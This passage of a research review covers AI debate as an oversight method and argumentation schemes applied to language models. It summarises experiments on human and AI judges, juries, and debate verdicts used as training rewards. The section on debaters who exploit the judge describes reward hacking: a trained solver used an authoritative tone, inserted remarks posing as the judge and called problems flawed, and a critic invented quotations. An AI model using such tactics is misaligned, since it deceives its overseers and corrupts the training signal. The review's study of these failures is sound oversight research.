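The changes of mind are more informative than the totals. After a consultancy, 41% of the people who had been wrong became right, and 44% of those who had been right became wrong. We would expect this if many people simply moved towards whatever the consultant told them. They also became much more confident. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong became right, but only 11% of those who had been right became wrong. Both debaters were the same model, Opus 4.5, so a difference in general skill can't explain this, but the model may argue less well for statements it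 has learned are false.

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = .028; a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect), but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who started with the broader false belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker than the evidence that it helped. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left more room to improve. If we compare only the final scores, debate leads by about 9 points, with a margin of error of roughly 15.

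In another experiment, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the plausible range is 49% to 67%, so this could be chance.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and group discussion experiments, judges were right about 61% of the time, and those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. A council could therefore act on confident verdicts and investigate the others. Relying on confident verdicts after a consultancy would be risky, because judges' confidence rose by 16 points while their accuracy fell slightly.

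### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

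The rise for GPT-5.2 is significant at the usual .05 threshold, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is not. Consultancy also lowered Sonnet 4's score, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Gemma, a very small model, ended up slightly below chance.

Most of these judges already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when it supplies information the judge lacks, but here it could supply little, and half of every transcript was an argument for something false. They also instructed some AI judges to hold the broader false belief. Under that instruction, Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to stay in character and to change their view if the reasons were strong enough.

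### Juries and voting

Carro and colleagues also tried combining the votes of several judges, as juries do. From answers they had already collected, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028 for the gain under each method). Weighted voting was the most accurate arrangement for human judges in the study, but it got only two more groups right than a simple majority, 47 instead of 45.

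Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the benefit of voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of people were right after the debate. If three people are each right with probability 0.586, independently of one another, the chance that at least two are right is

0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 ≈ 0.628.

The majority vote achieved almost exactly that. By the same formula, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge when each judge is right half the time, and less accurate when each is right less often. Voting also doesn't improve accuracy if the judges all make the same mistakes.

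People who read a debate and then discussed it in groups did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. The accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus.

Results from these uniform panels also suggest that wrong positions may persuade better. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Sonnet 4 to hold the true broader belief and others the false one, then looked at the judges who were outvoted. In panels of three, those with the true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief gave up a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. If this held generally, it would undermine the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

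The evidence for it is weak, however. In the panels of three that did not have to agree, the difference was not significant after allowing for confidence (p = .22). Carro and colleagues point out that the judges may just have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more stubbornly. The pattern also reversed in panels that mixed five models with different personas. Mixed panels of seven gained from discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%, though this design cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. The uniform panels do show that copies of one model tend to give way to the majority, whether or not it is right, so adding more copies is a poor way to build a jury.

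### Verdicts as rewards

When debate serves as a training method, the judge's verdict is the reward, so approving a wrong answer makes similar wrong answers more likely.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives better verdicts for this purpose. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged the answer right or wrong. The judge had access to the whole problem, and the experimenters did not assign anyone a position to defend. The consultancy version had no critic, and the proposer argued for its own answer.

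Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If three-quarters of the answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43. The table also shows how often the judge had checked the answer for itself, among the correct verdicts they reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
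| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair was 7.3 points with a simpler instruction to the judge, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. But the three large gains are significant, unlike the other two results.

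In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem. Such a judge accepts an argument from expert opinion without asking whether the source is an expert or what the opinion is based on.

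A single critique was enough, since further rounds of rebuttal left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that gained. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there did not come just from having more text to read. In June 2026 the same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added a mathematics task in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

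Elasky and colleagues didn't train any of the debaters, so their result doesn't show what happens when a debater has thousands of attempts to learn what fools a particular judge.

### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as rewards. Reward hacking means getting high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

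The problems came from competition mathematics, and their correct answers were known but not used in training. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family was trained in two roles, a solver who answers the problem and a critic who argues that the answer is wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. It gave eight verdicts on each exchange, and each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

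Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its solutions described problems as flawed, used an authoritative tone, and included remarks written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so the judge was clearly rewarding persuasive presentation over correct answers.

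With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. In a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a shorter account also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic wrote in bold capitals and quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.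 Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward went up whenever the solver's went down. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and let it argue any case as long as the solver improves. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a training method, but it doesn't help people who have to read the critiques and make a decision, such as a council deciding about a bridge.

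In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.

### Where the results conflict

Across these experiments, debate helped most when a debater could give the judge something to check, such as a verified quotation or an input on which a program fails. The debater also had to know something the judge didn't, and the judge had to do the checking. The results disagree on several other points.

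- **How large the gap between debater and judge should be.** Carro and colleagues suggest that a moderate gap works best, since Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to gain from it, and Gemma too weak to follow it. But people are presumably further from Opus 4.5 than most of the AI judges, and they improved. Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that AI judges do badly at debates because their training consists mostly of answering questions directly, which would explain this better than the size of the gap.
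- **Whether rebuttals help.** They made no difference for Elasky and colleagues. In the August 2026 training runs, a rebuttal by the solver helped when the judge was weak but not when it was at normal strength.
- **Whether the critic needs training.** Kenton and colleagues found that critics who did not learn alongside the solver brought no improvement. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and picking those the judge scored best. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and formal proof tasks, but picking stronger critiques brought no measurable gain. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and picking from existing drafts can't produce tactics that a model would learn only through long training.
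- **Whether debate reduces exploitation at all.** Kenton and colleagues describe another group's training runs on easier mathematics, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic got better at fooling the judge with spurious objections. The two sets of runs used different models, problems and limits on the debaters, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to count the judges' mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks whose answers nobody can verify.

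## Schemes and dialogue games applied to language models' arguments

Critical questions and dialogue games test arguments rather than answers, so researchers can use them even when nobody knows the right answer. According to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), most work on debate between language models measures the final answer or the judge's accuracy. Only a few groups have tried critical questions or dialogue games on models, and one had models and people play a version of Prakken's persuasion game.

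### Sounding persuasive and winning the game

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a program called PERSUASIO that runs a persuasion dialogue in ordinary English. It uses the six moves from Prakken's review: claim, why, since, concede, retract and question. A debate goes as follows:

1. The first speaker makes a one-sentence claim about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK, from an assigned left-wing or right-wing position. The second speaker opposes it.
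2. The speakers take turns of up to five sentences. A language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves.
3. The program updates the speaker's commitment store. To avoid duplicates, it asks a model whether a new statement means much the same as one already there.
4. A speaker who concedes the other's opening claim, or retracts their own, loses. The debate is a draw if this hasn't happened after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part.

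Mackenzie's game banned circular arguments, but the ban failed if a player repeated a claim in different words. Step 3 offers a way around this problem.

The players were 13 computer science students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), all old by late 2026. Each model played in three set-ups. In the simplest, a single model read the rules and replied. In the second, separate copies drafted sentences for each permitted type of move, and another copy picked the most persuasive. The third added a database of earlier political arguments. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between two people.

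Robinson and colleagues then ranked all 22 players twice, once by their wins in the game and once by how persuasive a crowd found them. For the second ranking, 3,234 people compared pairs of excerpts from different debates, with seven people judging each of 1,386 pairs. Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a strength θᵢ and estimates the chance that i beats j as e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). These are some of the largest differences:

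| Player | Place in the crowd's ranking | Place by formal wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with the database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with the database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, simplest set-up | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The crowd ranked the nine model set-ups in the top nine places. In the ranking by formal wins, a student came first, and the top ten included five students according to the paper's table, but six according to its text. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 38% of all pairs of players, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

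Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polished arguments are not reliably logically sound. The rankings support only the weaker claim that the models' lead over the students was smaller by formal wins than with the crowd. On average, the models came 5th with the crowd and 8th by formal wins, while the students came 16th and 14th. The models still did better than the typical student by formal wins, and students filled all of the last eight places in that ranking. The students' places are uncertain, because they played fewer than five debates each on average and the paper gives no margins of error.

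The rule for winning is a more serious problem. A player loses only by conceding or retracting the opening claim, and each model judged for itself whether it had done so. The instructions also described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. A player who never gives in therefore can't lose, however bad the arguments are. Prakken's running calculation of who is ahead would deal with such players, but PERSUASIO doesn't use it, so Ana could get a draw by repeating herself for 40 turns.

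The formal ranking therefore depends on both the quality of a player's arguments and the player's willingness to concede. A student who concedes to a good objection loses, and a model trained to be agreeable may give in to a bad one. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they concede, and suggest comparing their results with a neutral adjudicator's. If the program also recorded which earlier move each sentence answers, it could apply Prakken's calculation to the transcripts without anyone having to concede.

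It would still need accurate labels. On a test of 60 sentences, the three models labelled the six types of move with a macro-F1 of only 0.60 to 0.62. They mostly confused "why" with "question", and leaving out the "why" sentences raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.77. This confusion matters because only "why" calls on the other party to meet a burden of proof.

The crowd's ranking also has limits. People read four turns from the middle of a dialogue, so they could not see whether a player eventually answered an objection. They agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, although groups divided by age, sex or politics mostly produced similar overall rankings.

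### Concessions without a change of mind

A small study shows how little a concession can mean. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, the game that Yuan and two colleagues had designed to repair Mackenzie's. The rules were part of the model's instructions, and nobody enforced them. Before each reply, the model had to write down both sides' positions and choose a strategy, such as challenging a claim or demanding that the user resolve a contradiction.

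In early tests the model challenged its opponents too much, sometimes questioning every statement they made. Van Laar and Krabbe tried to restrain the same endless asking of "why?". Here the rules led to it, although nobody had written them to encourage obstruction. De Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and told the model when to concede.

People debated topics they chose with this version 28 times and with ordinary ChatGPT 10 times. They rated the version with the rules as more persuasive (3.8 out of 5, against 3.1) and more satisfying (3.8 against 3.2). The comparison is rough because the groups were small and ChatGPT's instructions also differed in other ways.

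The person conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with the rule-following version, and PERSUASIO would have recorded these as wins for the model. But only about 11% of participants who debated this version said their position had changed. Most of those who conceded had presumably run out of replies or patience, as we would expect if a commitment is not a belief.

Listeners' reactions also depended on whether they knew that an AI system was taking part. De Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who did not know reported a change of position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew or had been told that at least one speaker was an AI system. With five people in each group, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. No theory of argument would count an AI system's participation as a reason for or against the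 claim under debate.

### Can models see how a debate fits together?

De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models understand the structure of the debates they can sustain. Five professional annotators extracted the arguments from all 51 transcripts, including 13 debates between models. They scored whether each argument had reasons, whether the reasons were consistent, relevant and supportive, how convincing the argument was, and whether the speaker had dealt with counter-arguments. They also gave points for strength and named a winner. Four other models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, did the same task.

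The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between models and annotators ranged from 0 to about 0.6, depending on the model and the criterion, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. Some models often reported that an argument had no supporting reasons when the annotators had found some. Models were also less consistent than the annotators, whose choice of winner matched their own points 73% of the time, against 55% for the average model.

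These are poor results for judges, but they are only weak evidence that the models lack understanding. A model can disagree with a scoring guide because it reads the guide differently. Agreement among the annotators on the winner was only 0.41, so there was hardly a settled human view to match on that criterion. In 2025 De Wynter and Yuan concluded that an agent can keep up a convincing dialogue without knowing what it is talking about. In the published version, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), they instead question whether such an agent must *show* that it knows, which fits the evidence better.

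A formal method provides a fixed verdict to compare with, so Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested models against one called QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Dung's method sorts arguments into classes, while QuAD gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Attacks lower the score, support raises it, and strong arguments have more effect than weak ones. In this experiment every argument started at 0.5. An argument with one attacker and no supporters then scores

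0.5 × (1 − the attacker's score).

Of the three footbridge arguments, C attacks B and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so it keeps its 0.5. B gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and A gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The ranking C, A, B agrees with Dung's method, which accepts C and A and rejects B.

Sanayei and colleagues gave four models from 2024 the arguments from 19 online debates, and from the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models saw the arguments in order, without the links between them, and had to rank them by strength. The table gives the average rank correlation with QuAD, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

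| Instructions | Online debates | *Twelve Angry Men* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request to rank the arguments | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Three solved examples with the links worked out step by step | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Models did better on short debates. With the best instructions, they reached a correlation of 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments and 0.33 on the act with 39. Their results also depended on the order of the arguments, which doesn't affect QuAD's scores. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing any attacks or supports, the correlation for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

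A model can judge arguments well and still disagree with QuAD. Every argument starts at 0.5, so an absurd claim that nobody attacks ranks above a good one that has received a weak reply. A model that correctly ranks the absurd claim lower loses points in this test.

Sanayei and colleagues also had the models list which argument attacks or supports which, and this result is more useful for AI debate. Given solved examples, the models scored an F1 of up to 0.71 on the online debates and 0.59 on the play, where 1 would mean finding every link and inventing none. Once the links are right, a short program can calculate the scores without error, so there is little reason to let a model estimate them. The model could find the attacks and leave the program to work out which arguments survive, but the program would repeat the model's omissions. If the model missed the attack on Ana's argument from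 Ruiz, the program would accept that argument without qualification.

### Identifying schemes and writing questions

A reader has to recognise an argument's scheme before asking the scheme's critical questions. Pinto objected that recognising the scheme requires filling in the unstated premises first. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a program that rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. In a collection of 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers, websites and language models, about 41% of the premises in the finished lists were unstated in the original text.

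The program uses a language model to draft the list and translate it into logic. A solver then checks whether the premises imply the conclusion, and a model checks that the list is accurate, complete and has no unnecessary items. If either check fails, the model tries again. For presumptive arguments, the draft may include the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." As with Ana's argument, this makes the argument valid but moves all the doubt into the new premise.

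Ryu and colleagues compared two versions of the program. One sorted arguments into four broad types (deduction, induction, analogy, and inference to an explanation), and the other sorted them into 60 of Walton's schemes. A model chose the more faithful reconstruction in each pair, and it agreed with a human expert on 89% of a sample. The version with 60 schemes won 46.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. The longer list therefore did not make the reconstructions more faithful, which supports Hansen's worry that too many schemes make the method cumbersome. The list could still be useful for its critical questions.

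A 2025 competition, CQs-Gen, tested how well models write such questions. The organisers supplied short passages from political debates, already labelled with their schemes, and each entry had to produce three critical questions per passage. A question counted as useful if it could challenge an argument in the passage. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's paper, describes a system in which one model writes eight candidate questions and another selects three. The team's best entry scored 67.6 after people had checked the questions, so roughly a third of its questions were not useful.

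Favero and colleagues also tested whether the schemes helped, using two small open models from 2024:

| What the question writer received | Useful questions among those selected |
| --- | --- |
| The passage only | 57.7% |
| The passage and all its schemes | 56.5% |
| The passage and one scheme at a time | 51.6% |
| Pooled questions from the first two methods | 62.4% |

Schemes alone didn't improve the questions, and working through them one at a time made the questions worse. Pooling worked best, perhaps partly because it gave the selecting model more to choose from. But 81% of the questions that model chose from the pool came from the prompt with schemes. A sensible approach is therefore to use a scheme for some questions and leave room for others, such as whether anything has happened since the inspection.

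Choosing among the questions was harder than writing them. Picking three of the eight at random gave 55.9% useful questions, the model's picks gave 59.3%, and a perfect choice would have given 93.5%. The gap between the model and a perfect choice is somewhat exaggerated, because the automatic scoring compared each question with a reference list and gave no credit to questions that matched nothing on it, which made up 22.5% of the model's picks. Still, a debate judge who received all eight questions would have to do much of the selecting, and an irrelevant question can lead a judge to doubt a sound argument.

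### Putting critical questions to a model

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) makes the fullest use of schemes so far. It tests how well nine models can defend whatever verdict each gives on 200 moral dilemmas without an agreed answer.

An invented case shows the procedure. An engineer has promised an employer secrecy about a weak bridge, and a model advises warning the town because public safety matters more than the promise. The test has four phases:

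1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it presents to the user, and put each through the remaining phases.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme, usually from a list of 13, and adapts its critical questions to the case. Here the scheme is value-based practical reasoning, which argues from a value and a goal to an action. One question would be whether the engineer could protect the public in another way, such as persuading the employer to close the bridge.
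3. The model answers the questions.
4. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, first one by one and then as a whole. These are the requirements that Godden and Walton used to justify critical questions in the first place. The judges also score whether the model kept to a stable position.

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one requirement, and a person settled the other cases. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because only 18% of the defences failed. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed on 29% of the defences from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30% of those from Llama 3.3, the two models with the most failures.

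| Model | Defences that failed a requirement | Dilemmas with the same scheme in reasoning and justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | Not measured |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

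The failures were mostly of sufficiency, where an answer was reasonable and relevant but did not give enough reason for the verdict. Irrelevant answers were very rare. Two models account for about two-thirds of the failures, and Llama's result is partly technical, because it often did not follow the required format. Sonnet judged its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed them on overall sufficiency at nearly the same rate as Sonnet did.

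Henselmans and colleagues found that the weak defences were about as long as the strong ones but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" roughly 50% more often than the other defences. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1% of the defences. Much more often they kept the original verdict but qualified it, a kind of hedging for which dialogue games have no move. The model in the example might reply that the engineer should *probably* warn the town, *depending on* how the employer responds.

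Qualifying the advice is the right response if the employer would close the bridge on request, because the objection is then a good one. But if the model would have added "depending on" no matter what it was asked, it is avoiding commitment. The scoring lowers the mark in both cases, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge, so Sonnet's 54.8% could come from evasiveness or from taking the questions seriously. Someone would have to read the questions to find out which.

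Each of the eight models with readable reasoning appeared, on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, to justify its verdict with a different scheme from the one it had used to reach it. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications, while value-based practical reasoning fell from about 72% to 67%. A judge who sees only the justification might therefore ask the critical questions for a scheme the model did not use to reach its verdict.

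Some of these changes may come from the labelling, since Sonnet alone assigned the schemes and many arguments fit more than one. Also, the "reasoning" for Sonnet and Gemini was only a summary written by the provider.

The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, usually by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they could see both texts when defending the reasoning and only one when defending the justification, which alone might explain such a small difference.

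This method needs no answer key, which is its main attraction for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't settle. But without one, two models could defend opposite verdicts and both get full marks. The questioning also stopped after one round, so nobody followed up on weak answers, and no opponent had a reason to look for the most damaging question.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave critical questions or a commitment record to the judge of an AI debate and measured whether the verdicts improved. Henselmans and colleagues used critical questions on one model at a time. PERSUASIO kept commitment records, but the people who judged the excerpts never saw them. Chang and Chang (2026) propose in *TRACE* a standard record of a model's claims, schemes, objections and burdens of proof, but have not yet tested it. The closest attempt in AI debate is still the structured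 format that Barnes and colleagues tried with human debaters. It changed what the debaters could do but did not give the judge a separate tool.

The experiment would be fairly simple. It could start from debates about questions with known answers that most judges don't know, like the pairs of statements that Carro and colleagues used. Judges would give an answer before and after reading, and chance would decide which of five packages each judge received:

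| What the judge receives with the transcript | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | Shows how well ordinary debate works |
| General advice to check every argument carefully | Separates the effect of the tools from that of extra attention |
| Critical questions for the schemes the debaters used | Tests the questions |
| A record of what each debater has claimed, withdrawn and left unanswered | Tests the commitment store |
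| The questions and the record | Tests whether they work better together |

The group given general advice is essential because any checklist makes people read more slowly, and that alone could help them do better than people given only the transcript.

The two tools should help with different mistakes, so the analysis should sort the debates by what the dishonest side did. Critical questions should help most when a debater cites a source who lacks the right expertise or evidence. The record should help when a debater dodges a challenge or quietly changes a claim, as happened in the 2019 debates at OpenAI. Neither tool should help much against an obfuscated argument, where each step passes its own critical questions. If the gains followed a different pattern, the explanation for them would probably be wrong.

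People should prepare the questions and the record in the first version. The models that researchers have tested confuse "why" with "question" and choose critical questions only a little better than chance, so a failure with automatic tools could come from the labelling. A second version could use current models for the same work and measure how much of the benefit remains.

A study testing such a tool would have to be larger than most debate studies. Suppose judges are right 58% of the time after an ordinary debate, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and the tool raises this to 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual .05 threshold, researchers would need about 360 independent verdicts in each of five groups, or 1,800 in all. Carro and colleagues had 92 judges in their main debate experiment.

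Even a clear improvement would apply only to debaters who had not adapted to the tools. Like the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained, a debater could learn to exploit its judge. If the judge had a list of critical questions, the debater might answer them all in advance, inventing qualifications for its experts and inspections of the foundations. The experiment should therefore train debaters against each type of judge and then repeat the comparison, with people checking how many of the answers to the critical questions are true.
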